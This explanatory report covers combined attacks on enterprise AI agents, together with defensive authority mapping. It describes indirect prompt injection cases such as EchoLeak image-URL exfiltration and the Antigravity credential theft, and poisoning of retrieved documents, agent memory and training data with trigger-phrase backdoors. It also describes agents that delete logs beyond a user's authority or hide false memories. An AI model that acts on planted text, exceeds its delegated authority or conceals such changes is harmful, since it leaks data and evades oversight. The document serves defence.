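# Combined attacks on enterprise AI systems: prompt manipulation with poisoned data, stolen identities and supply-chain compromise

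## What an enterprise AI system is made of, and the four kinds of attack on it

An enterprise AI system consists of a language model, the company data it reads, the identities it acts under and the tools it can use. The model is a program that produces text by predicting one piece after another. It connects to ordinary business software such as document stores, mail servers, customer databases and login services. Companies use these systems to answer staff questions, sort support tickets and write code, and increasingly let them finish a task without a person approving each step.

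Attackers can target any part of the system and use one part to reach another. In a combined attack, a step against the model or its data and a conventional step, such as stealing a password, depend on each other. Attacks can mix the two because of how companies build these systems. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Middle*, reviewed 198 papers on attacks and defences and concluded that systems built around language models inherit the threats of common software and add new ones.

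### One request, followed through

Suppose a facilities officer asks the company assistant to find out when the office-cleaning contract ends and email the notice terms to the head of department. The officer has signed in, so the application can identify who made the request. Before sending the request to the model, the application places it below a system prompt, the standing instructions that the developers wrote.

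The system then retrieves stored documents that match the query and adds them to what the model reads before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Here the search returns two pages of the contract and a letter the cleaning firm sent last month. Nobody at the company wrote the letter, but the model now reads it as reference material alongside the contract.

All of this goes into the context window, the text that the model can take into account when it produces its next output. The window holds the system prompt, the officer's request, the retrieved pages and descriptions of the available tools. In some systems it also holds agent memory, the notes that an agent saves in one session and reads in later ones. The software turns all of this text into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes.

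To send an email, the model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the mail tool and fills in a recipient and a message. The surrounding software reads that text and runs the tool, since the model cannot run it itself. The tool's reply goes back into the context window, and the model produces the next step. An AI system that chooses and carries out actions in this way, as well as answering in text, is an agent. Many companies connect their tools through a tool server, or MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. Six national cyber agencies jointly warn in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that a tool can send potentially arbitrary instructions back to the model.

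The mail server requires proof of permission. This is usually an access token, a string that proves a permission already granted, and whoever holds it can usually use it without a password or second factor. The token may carry the officer's authority through delegation, a grant that lets one person or program act with another's authority. Or it may belong to a non-human identity, an account or role used by software rather than a person. Either way, the server checks that the token is valid and covers sending mail. It cannot check whether the officer wanted this particular email or whether a sentence in the cleaning firm's letter led to it.

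### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Developers intend the model to follow the system prompt's instructions, respond to the user's requests and treat documents only as information. To mark the difference, model providers label each stretch of text with its role (system, user, tool output and so on) and train models to give some roles priority over others. Researchers can measure whether those labels persist inside the model.

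*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a test in which the style of a text, rather than its label, determined which role a model internally assigned to it. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to recognise the role of a piece of text. The training data was the same web text under five different labels, so the probes could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening that included the model's reasoning before it answered. With correct labels, the probes gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning. With no labels, the probability was 83%. When the researchers labelled the whole conversation as the user's words, it was again 85%, and the probability for "user" was 2%.

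The same measure predicts whether attacks succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes detected the least confusion about roles to 70% where they detected the most. This is a correlation, but Ye and colleagues also ran a test that was closer to a causal one. They reworded hostile text so that it made the same argument but no longer sounded like a trusted role, and its success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

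Models do not obey every injected command. In the same study, which tested models of the GPT-5 generation or older, simple, familiar injections worked 0–2% of the time on all but one model. Ye and colleagues attribute this to models recognising known attacks from training, and point to human testers who have approached 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. A low success rate for known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a new attack will fail.

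### Where the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction even though the text's author had no authority to instruct the model. The software developer Simon Willison popularised the name in 2022. It alludes to SQL injection, a far older attack on websites (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*).

SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A badly written website builds its query by pasting a visitor's text into the middle of a command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can then change what the command does, and may read or alter the whole database. Parameterised queries prevent this. The website sends the database a fixed command with empty slots, and sends the visitor's text separately as values for those slots. The database engine interprets the command before it fills the slots,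 so nothing in a value can become part of the command.

Language models have no exact equivalent. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made this argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. A database engine carries out instructions and stores or uses data, and it handles the two separately. A model has a single operation, predicting the next token from all the tokens so far, so it has no separate slot for the cleaning firm's letter. Developers can mark the letter as data, train the model to give such passages less weight, or scan them for suspicious wording. Each of these makes an attack harder, but the model still has no built-in separation between instructions and data. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have the complete fix that SQL injection has.

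Both attacks happen because a system fails to keep instructions apart from data, but that failure can be fixed in only one of them. The practical danger is that experienced web developers may hear "injection" and assume that the right library call will prevent it. David C advises them to treat prompt injection as a risk that remains after every precaution, and to abandon the use if the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

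The analogy with SQL injection also understates the damage prompt injection can do. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) found that the effects of SQL injection are largely confined to the database, while those of prompt injection extend to whatever permissions, tools and connected services the application has. The outcome of a prompt injection also varies from one run to the next, so a single failed attempt is little evidence that an application is safe.

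### Four kinds of attack

Prompt engineering is choosing words to get better results from a model. Developers do it routinely when they write system prompts, and the six agencies recommend it, alongside retrieval, as a way to reduce errors. Prompt-level manipulation is any deliberate wording of input to steer a model where an attacker wants it to go. It uses the same techniques as prompt engineering but differs in who writes the input, with what authority and for what purpose. Because an attacker's sentence can look much like a developer's, manipulation is hard to catch with filters that look for suspicious phrases.

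The NCSC's example of manipulation is a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may do so. This is indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrives in content the system reads. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction into the system as its user. Brodt and colleagues note that the indirect form scales without further effort, because one planted document can affect every user whose application retrieves it.

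People often confuse injection with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do what its safety training or standing instructions forbid. Brodt and colleagues treat injection as the attacker's initial access and jailbreaking as a later gain in privilege, which they observe the attacker may not need. Inside a company, sending an email or opening a contract is part of the assistant's job, so it may not refuse an injected request to do either. Willison adds that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss injection as a problem of chatbots embarrassing their makers.

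Data poisoning places false information or instructions where a model will train on, retrieve or remember them. For example, an attacker might edit an internal help page to list their own phone number as the IT helpdesk's, and the assistant would then give that number to everyone who asks. The page contains no instruction, and the model behaves correctly in repeating what the page says, but the number is wrong. If the planted text does contain an instruction, the attack is both data poisoning and indirect prompt injection.

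In identity compromise, the attacker gets hold of an account, key or token and acts as its owner. For example, if a programmer leaves an agent's access token in a shared script, an outsider who copies it can call the agent's services directly, without manipulating a model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say such theft is easier when keys are left unchanged for long periods, shared between agents or poorly protected. They also note that detection tools tuned to normal behaviour may miss an intruder who uses a trusted agent's identity.

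A supply-chain attack compromises a supplier, package, tool or build process to reach those who depend on it. The agencies describe a hypothetical company whose support agent uses a scheduling component from another firm. The company gave the component broad access at start-up without ever reviewing its privileges. An attacker who takes over the component can use the agent to reach account-management functions, and from there the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

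These four kinds of attack do not exactly match any official list. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks the main risks to applications built on language models. In August 2026 it put prompt injection first for the third time running, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that recorded cases are relatively few. The full ranking, in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, has separate entries for supply-chain risks and for data and model poisoning, but none for stolen identities. OWASP (2025) covers those in a separate list for agents, under identity and privilege abuse, so a company that uses only the first list could miss one of the four kinds of attack.

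### Borrowed authority and the way out

Much of the harm in these examples comes from a program using its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, and the idea is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

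Every permission check had worked as designed. Hardy attributed the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources, its operators and its user, when it could not specify which one it was relying on for a given write. Hardy proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a file and authorise its use. The user would supply a capability for the output file instead of a name, and the compiler would use that capability to write debugging output and its own to write statistics.

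The agencies describe an AI version of this problem, in which an update agent can write to the whole file system so that it can install patches. A user outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and, in the same message, to delete the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. Hardy could fix the compiler by making it specify whose authority it was using for each write. But an agent receives instructions from different people in one sequence of tokens, which is why David C calls a language model "inherently confusable". The worst case to plan for is therefore that an attacker can do whatever direct access to the agent's tools would allow.

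For the theft of data, Willison offers a test that a non-specialist can apply. It looks for three capabilities, which together make up the "lethal trifecta":

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside

An attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into sending private data out. The ability to send data out is the easiest to overlook, because any tool that makes a web request provides it, even one that only loads an image or displays a link for the user to click. The cleaning-contract request meets all three conditions even though nobody did anything unusual: the contract is private, an outside firm wrote the letter, and the mail tool may be able to write to any address.

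The security firm PromptArmor demonstrated the pattern in 2025 against Antigravity, Google's programming environment. Willison reports that a planted web page posing as an integration guide led the Gemini model to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them to a hostile site through a browser agent. Vendors have quickly fixed most such flaws in their own products, usually by blocking the outward channel. But a company that connects tools from several sources has no vendor to fix the flaws that their combination creates. The trifecta is also a test only for theft, so it does not cover the update agent, which can delete logs without an outward channel.

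### Why the four combine

Each kind of attack has a gap that another can fill.

| Kind of attack | What it supplies | What it lacks alone |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt manipulation | Influence over what the agent does next | A route into the context window, and permissions worth borrowing |
| Data poisoning | Trust: a place in material the system already relies on | The right to edit that material, and tools that turn a wrong answer into an action |
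| Identity compromise | Access: a valid login or token | Any permission the stolen account does not have |
| Supply-chain compromise | Reach: a foothold with many customers at once | Knowledge of where each customer keeps what is worth taking |

A stolen staff account, for instance, may have no payment rights but still be able to edit a page that a payment agent retrieves. The attacker can then use ordinary access to influence an agent with greater permissions. Manipulating an agent can also give an attacker access, as in the Antigravity case, where planted text exposed credentials that an intruder could then use in a conventional break-in. A tampered tool can work without any information about its host by having the agent search the company documents it can already access.

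The agencies' procurement scenario combines several of these exchanges. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and uses carefully worded requests to change contracts and approve payments. These actions look like a trusted agent's normal work in the audit log, which delays discovery. Tighter vetting of the tool might have kept the attacker out, and narrower permissions for the agent would have limited the loss even after the tool was compromised.

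## Mapping who and what can make the system act

To defend an enterprise AI system, a company first needs a map of authority, which records who and what can make the system act. The map is a graph whose nodes are people, accounts, agents, tools and stores of text, and whose arrows represent control. For example, an arrow from a mailbox to an agent means that anyone who can put text in the mailbox may be able to direct the agent. In the six agencies' procurement scenario, an up-to-date map would have shown that other agents had come to rely on the purchasing agent.

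The procedure has three steps: list the parts, mark the places where outsiders can write, and draw the arrows.

### Listing the parts and the places where outsiders can write

The list can follow the trust graph in *The Trust Cascade*, which the security firm CYFIRMA published in August 2026. The graph has six layers, filled in here for the cleaning-contract request.

| Layer | What to list | In the cleaning-contract request |
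|---|---|---|
| Principals | People, agents and services on whose behalf something happens | The facilities officer; the assistant |
| Credentials | Passwords, keys and tokens that prove who a principal is | The officer's login; the assistant's token for the mail server |
| Delegations | Grants of authority from one principal to another | The officer's consent for the assistant to send mail |
| Places of execution | Software in which the granted authority takes effect | The application that runs tool calls; the mail tool |
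| Scopes | What each grant permits | The folders the assistant can read and the addresses it can write to |
| Objectives | What an attacker would want | The contract terms; a message that seems to come from the officer |

CYFIRMA adds a policy node between the delegations and the places of execution. It covers limits on time, purpose and individual actions, and any approval that an action needs. If a company has none of these, a grant made for one task can still be used for everything its scope allows.

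The trust graph is a conceptual model without measured probabilities. The firm illustrates it with four publicly reported cases, which it does not treat as a representative sample. Defenders can use the graph to find attack routes, but not to tell which ones an attacker is likely to take.

The next step is to mark every place where an outsider can write, including mailboxes, upload forms, public web pages and replies from another firm's tool server. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SOK*, call an attacker who uses such places a "runtime supplier", because the agent picks up the attacker's documents or tools while it works, after any check the company made at installation. In their example, an agent booking a business trip searches for hotels, reads a blog that mentions a corporate discount, and downloads a software library that the blog suggests. Nobody could have listed that blog in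 advance, so the map should mark whole classes of source, such as "any web page".

### Deciding where the arrows go

Ordinary permission reviews tend to miss connections where the acting identity changes. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) describes an employee with few rights who may use an agent built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The agent's maker connected it to a sensitive system with the maker's own credentials, so that system checks the maker's permissions instead of the employee's. If the maker lets anyone with the link use the agent, a stranger gets the same access. A colleague who can edit the agent's instructions has even more power, because they can change what it does under the maker's identity. For each agent, the map needs to show who can invoke it, who can edit it and whose identity it acts under.

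Shamir works for SpecterOps, which sells a tool that draws these maps for Microsoft systems. The tool adds an arrow for a borrowed identity only after confirming the setting, and it omits several relationships that it cannot yet collect reliably. This keeps false routes off the map, but a route with no arrow may still be open. On a hand-drawn map, a dotted line can mark a suspected connection until someone checks it.

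Control can also pass between agents as ordinary text. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a messaging agent to read out a new text message. The message contains an instruction for a second agent, which manages the phone's settings, to uninstall an app, and the messaging agent passes it on. A list of human users and their permissions would not show this connection between the agents.

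The threat model in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) assumes that an attacker may fully control what any agent's model produces, while login servers and permission checks work correctly. A map based on that assumption has an arrow to each agent from everyone who can write text the agent reads. This overstates the danger of any single attempt, since many injections fail, but the map is meant to record what could happen. It should also include every tool an agent can call, even those outside its usual work. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that the model determines the order of tool calls as it reads its context, including untrusted text, rather than following a sequence fixed in advance.

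Each arrow needs its scope written beside it so that a reader can see whether authority narrows at each handover. *DelegateGuard* (2026) traces many failures to "delegation without attenuation", meaning that an agent hands over broader permissions than a subtask needs, and those permissions outlast their purpose. For example, an agent that needs to read one invoice might receive access to the whole mailbox.

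The last step is to check that each restriction on the map actually removes an arrow. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined three coding agents against a list of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the working folder or reading a file of credentials. One agent, OpenCode, has a planning mode that restricts its usual file-editing tool, but it could still edit files by running commands or handing work to other agents. It could bring about the same 537 outcomes in planning mode as in normal mode. Another agent, Gemini CLI, loses the ability to run commands in its planning mode, and its total fell to 76.

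A setting can also change who must take part while leaving the possible outcomes almost the same. In OpenAI's Codex, the modes that require approval allowed 597 outcomes and the full-access mode allowed 599, but the share that the model could bring about alone rose from 53% to 100%. Chen and colleagues conclude that a control changes authority only if it removes routes to an outcome or requires more participants on the routes that remain.

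### The seven stages of promptware

The map shows connections but not the order in which an attack unfolds. The "promptware kill chain", which Brodt and colleagues proposed in January 2026, supplies an order. Promptware is their name for prompts that attackers engineer to behave like malware, and a kill chain is a sequence of steps that defenders can try to interrupt. It has seven stages:

1. Initial access begins when the attacker plants text and ends when the text enters the context window. It needs a source that the application reads.
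2. Privilege escalation is jailbreaking, which not every attack needs. "Privilege" here means the model's willingness to act, since no account gains new rights.
3. Reconnaissance uses the model to find out which files, tools and other agents are within reach. Conventional intruders usually do this before they break in, whereas here it happens afterwards. Attackers who already know the application do not need it.
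4. Persistence keeps the planted text available for later sessions. Text in a stored document comes back only when a search retrieves it, while text in long-term memory can enter every later conversation.
5. Command and control lets the attacker send fresh orders. It needs persistence and an application that fetches untrusted content from the internet. In a 2024 demonstration, instructions saved in ChatGPT's memory made it return repeatedly to a public website for new commands.
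6. Lateral movement spreads the text to other agents, applications or users. Morris II, a worm that researchers demonstrated in 2024, caused email assistants to copy its instructions into outgoing messages.
7. Actions on objective are the harm itself, such as stealing data, moving money or running the attacker's code. The application's permissions and tools set the limit.

Attackers can skip or merge stages, or carry out several at once. The only fixed dependency Brodt and colleagues name between later stages is that command and control requires persistence. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they advise defenders to assume that attackers will gain initial access and to stop the attack at a later stage.

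### What the chain and the graph each miss

The kill chain follows a prompt through an application, so it doesn't cover an intruder who copies an agent's token and uses it directly. Brodt and colleagues' definition of promptware also excludes conventional software exploits. The chain covers only the first part of some attacks. In demonstrations against Claude's computer-use feature and the coding agent Devin, a web page led the agent to run code, and ordinary malware then kept control of the machine. The trust graph can include all of these attacks, because an attack can enter it at a stolen token or a compromised supplier as well as at a manipulated prompt.

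But the graph does not represent time. An arrow from a document store to an agent does not show how long planted text will persist or whether the model will refuse to act on it. The kill chain helps with these questions. For each agent on the map, a defender can ask what planted text could cause the agent to discover, where the text could remain and which other agents could receive it.

Yang and colleagues point out that agents' outputs often return as inputs, so a route in either model can loop, though both models are easy to misread as straight lines. For example, one agent writes a note, another acts on it, and the result goes back to the first agent. A map should include these loops because a single planted text can keep coming back through them.

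A complete route on the map also does not prove that an attack could follow it from start to finish. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, analysed a scenario in which many agents carry a dormant instruction until a later message triggers it, and they then destroy data and backups together. Published work supports the individual steps, but in the evidence he reviewed, up to 5 August 2026, Matsuoka found no public record of an attack that completed the whole sequence. He therefore grades the evidence for each step separately and does not treat it as evidence for the full path. A company can do the same by noting beside each arrow whether it has tested the connection, knows of a case elsewhere or is only assuming it.

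### EchoLeak and other borderline cases

A map will show many routes that are dangerous without being combined attacks. Three questions separate them:

- Did planted text or false data change what a model did?
- Did the attacker also take control of an account, credential, machine or piece of software by conventional means?
- Did the attack need both steps to reach its objective?

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, illustrates the second question. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email, files and chats. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who had no account at the target company and could only send an email to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its search could retrieve that email together with internal documents. Instructions in the email then led Copilot to put confidential data in the web address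 of an image in its answer. The employee's browser loaded the image without a click, which sent the data to the attacker.

The attack depended on several failures in sequence. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions let the email through, and Copilot let a stranger's text influence what it did with internal files. The chat page accepted images only from approved addresses, but one of those addresses belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from elsewhere. Keeping outside email away from internal documents, or closing the route through the Teams service, would have stopped the attack.

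Researchers at Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public in June. The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE lists the flaw as critical, at 9.3 out of 10 (*CVE-2025-32711*, 2025), but *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) reports that Microsoft confirmed it affected no customers. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known prompt injection developed into a working method of stealing data from a production system, while Willison (2025) describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

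EchoLeak falls narrowly outside the definition of a combined attack because the attacker stole no identity and tampered with no software. The Teams service did what it would have done for other callers. Yet Ravia, who headed the research team, describes the chain as a mixture of AI flaws and "traditional vulnerabilities", and counts the way around the approved-address list among the latter. McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025), in *Prompt Injection 2.0*, use the broader term "hybrid threats" for prompt injection joined to a conventional web exploit, which would fit EchoLeak well. The narrower definition is more useful for assigning work because the attacks it covers, unlike EchoLeak, could also have been stopped by protecting a company's accounts or suppliers.

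CYFIRMA treats EchoLeak as a boundary case too, and places the attack's entry point directly at the agent, past the delegation and policy nodes. The attack did begin there, but a map of authority should still include the delegation, because Copilot could reach the confidential files only through the employee's access. The narrower that access, the less the attacker could have extracted through the email.

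A breach of an AI supplier does not count as a combined attack if nobody manipulates the supplier's model. CYFIRMA reports that malware on the computer of an employee at Context.ai, an AI company, captured work credentials in February 2026. Someone at another company, Vercel, had given Context.ai's product broad access to a Vercel work account, and the attacker used that access to enter a Vercel environment and read stored settings. The attacker went through an AI product but did not use planted text. The same is true of the 2025 theft of tokens from Salesloft's Drift. CYFIRMA classes both as "trust cascade" intrusions because its test requires movement between two areas of trust but not manipulation of a model.

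Attackers' use of AI is not enough for an incident to qualify either. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that AI agents had assisted a conventional intrusion into government systems in July 2026. The attackers were using those agents themselves, and CYFIRMA's account mentions no manipulation of the government's own models, so this incident is also out of scope. The Devin demonstration, however, meets all three criteria. The attacker needed the injected instruction to get the malware onto the machine, and needed the malware to stay in control.

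### A map for a company with three agents

A hypothetical translation agency uses three AI agents. The intake agent reads clients' emails and opens a ticket for each job. The scheduling agent assigns jobs, reads messages from freelance translators and uses a calendar tool that another firm runs. Both of these agents and the human project managers read and write tickets. The payments agent holds the only token for the payment system. It accepts refund requests from the intake agent and requests for translators' fees from the scheduling agent.

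An attacker has four places to start. Anyone can send an email, and any registered translator can send a message. Someone who compromises the calendar firm can control the tool's replies, and a thief with a project manager's login can edit tickets. Eight routes lead from outside to the payment system, not counting those that pass through the same node twice. Each ends with the step from the payments agent to the payment system, so the table stops at the payments agent.

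| Starting point | Route using the refund delegation | Route using the fee delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Client's email | Intake → payments | Intake → tickets → scheduling → payments |
| Translator's message | Scheduling → tickets → intake → payments | Scheduling → payments |
| Calendar tool | Scheduling → tickets → intake → payments | Scheduling → payments |
| Stolen manager's login | Tickets → intake → payments | Tickets → scheduling → payments |

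Attacks that start from the calendar tool or the stolen login would be combined attacks, because a conventional compromise lets the attacker plant text that the agents read. An attacker who starts from an email or a translator's own message needs only prompt injection.

If the agency withdraws the intake agent's right to request refunds, the middle column disappears and the count falls from eight to four, but all four starting points still lead to the payment system. An attacker who begins with an email now has to get planted text through two agents before it reaches the payments agent, which is harder but not impossible. An attacker who begins with a translator's message can still use the same short route.

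The count also doesn't measure how much money could be lost. If the agency had capped refunds at £50 but allowed fees of up to £3,000, it would have removed half the routes but left most of the possible loss.

To close every route, the agency could withdraw both delegations or block the one arrow that all eight routes share, from the payments agent to the payment system. Matsuoka calls a group of controls that closes every path a "cut set". Either choice would end automatic payments, so the agency might prefer to require a person's approval at the shared arrow, which would keep the routes but add a participant to each. Chen and colleagues give the example of a bank where a case handler could once pay a client alone but can now only request the payment, which a reviewer must approve.

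At the translation agency, the person who approves payments should use an account that cannot edit tickets. If a project manager approves payments, a thief with that manager's login can plant a false ticket and then approve the resulting payment.

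## Checking what the system reads: documents, memory and training data

At the translation agency, anyone who can edit a ticket can influence the agents that read it. The same is true of any other text an enterprise AI system reads. Poisoned data can sit in training data, retrieved documents or agent memory, which differ in who can write to them, how long the effect lasts and how a defender removes the poisoned data.

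| Place | Who can write there | How long the effect lasts | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone whose web pages the model's maker collects; for a company's own training, whoever supplies the examples | As long as the company uses that model, though further clean training can weaken it | Retrain the model or replace it |
| Retrieved documents | Staff, customers, suppliers and anyone else who can add to or edit what the search covers | Until someone corrects the document, and only for questions that retrieve it | Correct or delete the document and its copy in the search index |
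| Agent memory | The agent itself, influenced by anything it reads, and anyone who can edit its memory files | Until the entry expires or someone deletes it | Delete the entry and any later entries derived from it |

### Training data

Model makers start with pretraining, which means training a model on a very large body of text, much of it from the public web. They then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, to make it a useful assistant. Few companies pretrain a model, but many can fine-tune one on their own records.

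An attacker who poisons either stage often wants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. Ordinary tests can miss the backdoor because the testers do not know the phrase.

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an implausible amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

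The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for a model with 13 billion parameters.

The behaviour in the main test was harmless, and Anthropic says the result applies to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The researchers did not test whether such a backdoor survives the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, or whether a similar number of documents could make an agent take a harmful action. In a smaller experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

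The study's fine-tuning experiments matter most to companies that fine-tune their own models. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. A company that doubts one batch of examples therefore cannot make it safe by adding more good ones, and has to find out who supplied the batch.

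### Retrieved documents and the two conditions

Retrieval poisoning is easier to arrange because the attacker only has to place text where the system will search. To rank documents, the search software converts each stored text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for the question and then compares the two. In the notation of Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, the score of a text T for a question Q is:

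S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Here f_Q and f_T produce the embeddings, and Sim measures how closely they match. The system gives the model the k highest-scoring texts, where k is chosen by the developers. The formula has no term for who wrote the text or whether it is true.

A planted text must meet two conditions for the attack to work. The retrieval condition is that it scores among the top k texts for the attacker's target question. The generation condition is that the model then relies on it and gives the attacker's answer. Suppose k is 5 and the fifth-best genuine document scores 0.71. A false page about payment terms that scores 0.70 never reaches the model. A page that scores 0.75 does, but the attack still fails if the model bases its answer on the other four pages.

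Zou and colleagues tested this with 100 factual questions and chose a wrong answer for each. They added five false texts per question to a database of about 2.7 million texts from Wikipedia. The simulated attacker could not read the database or query the search software or the model. Google's PaLM 2 still gave the chosen wrong answer to 97% of the questions, and the other seven models did so for 88% to 97%.

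Both conditions were necessary. Texts that only resembled the question were retrieved in every search but produced the wrong answer 3% of the time. Texts designed only to steer the model were never retrieved and succeeded 2% of the time. Plain false passages, written without regard to the search, made up about half of what the system retrieved and succeeded 69% of the time.

That last figure matters most for a company, because an insider can edit an existing page, which works better than adding a plain false passage. A page on payment terms already ranks well for questions on that topic. Changing one number on it doesn't affect the ranking, so the insider meets the retrieval condition without any technical skill.

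In the main test the system retrieved five texts, so the five planted ones could take up all five places. The attack succeeded less often when the system retrieved more texts, because genuine ones then reached the model too. Companies should not count on this protection, because a supplier's bank details, for example, may appear on only one page, which leaves no genuine copy to contradict a false one.

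The models in that study date from 2023, so its percentages do not describe current systems. Later work has lowered the number of texts an attacker needs. The attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) used only one planted text per question and still outperformed earlier attacks. *TRIS* (2026) proposes a defence and observes that retrieval systems trust retrieved evidence by default.

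Brodt and colleagues list two 2025 flaws in commercial products that also show how easily an outsider's text can enter a company's search. In GeminiJack, an attacker could trigger data theft just by sharing a document or calendar invitation with a user of Google's Gemini Enterprise. In ForcedLeak, the attacker's text entered Salesforce's customer records through a public sales enquiry form. When an agent later read the record, data could leave through a web domain whose registration had expired. Salesforce still trusted the domain, and anyone could buy it for $5.

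### Agent memory and the two forms of persistence

Brodt and colleagues describe poison in a document as having retrieval-dependent persistence, because the model reads it only when a question leads the system to retrieve that document. Poison in memory has retrieval-independent persistence if the application loads that memory into every conversation. The model is then certain to read the text, though it may still refuse to act on it.

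Some agents search their memory in the same way as a document store, so the word "memory" in a product's description does not show how the system loads stored text. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, therefore classify stored text by how the system loads it. Loading is unconditional if the system always includes the text, and conditional if a search, a file access or a tool call has to fetch it.

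Text can also move from one group to the other. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, planted hostile rules in the files that two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, use as memory. One rule, placed in a notes file that the agent opened only when the file seemed relevant, told the agent to install an outdated software package with known flaws. GPT-5.2, running in Codex, did not install the package, but it copied the requirement into the main instruction file, which Codex loads at the start of every session.

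Businesses have already tried to plant text in assistants' memory for commercial gain. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The prompts were behind website buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. A click opened the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Weeks later, a finance director who asked the assistant to compare suppliers might get a biased answer without connecting it to the button.

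All 31 were real businesses promoting themselves. Microsoft counted attempts, which varied in effectiveness between assistants and over time. In several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The method is still difficult to defend against because the request arrives as the user's own words, so a system that marks outside content as untrusted would not mark it.

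Researchers disagree about how easily an outsider can write to an agent's memory without such a click. In preliminary tests, Gadgil and colleagues found that outside content rarely got an agent to overwrite its memory files. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, had far more success with a single malicious email among ordinary ones. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved a false memory, did not reveal this in its reply and acted on the memory in a later session. This happened in 49 of 56 cases with OpenClaw, a personal agent, running GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 with an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code software running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

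The two results are compatible because the studies tested different attacks. Zhang and colleagues trained a model specifically to write the emails, and they targeted memory that the agents update during normal work. The files in the other study hold standing instructions, which agents seem to guard more closely. Defenders should plan for the more determined attacker, especially where an agent checks a mailbox in the background and nobody reads each reply.

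Xie and colleagues measured where such attacks fail by running 486 cases on five models. In each case, an agent received hostile content in one session and an innocent request in the next. The attacks succeeded 42% of the time, and the stage at which they failed varied by model. In the online-shopping tests, GLM-5.1 saved the hostile content only 37% of the time but acted on it whenever it was retrieved. Llama-3.1-8B, a much older and smaller model, saved it 96% of the time and acted on it in 40% of the cases where it was retrieved. A company that replaces one model with another may therefore inherit entries that the old model ignored but the new one will act on.

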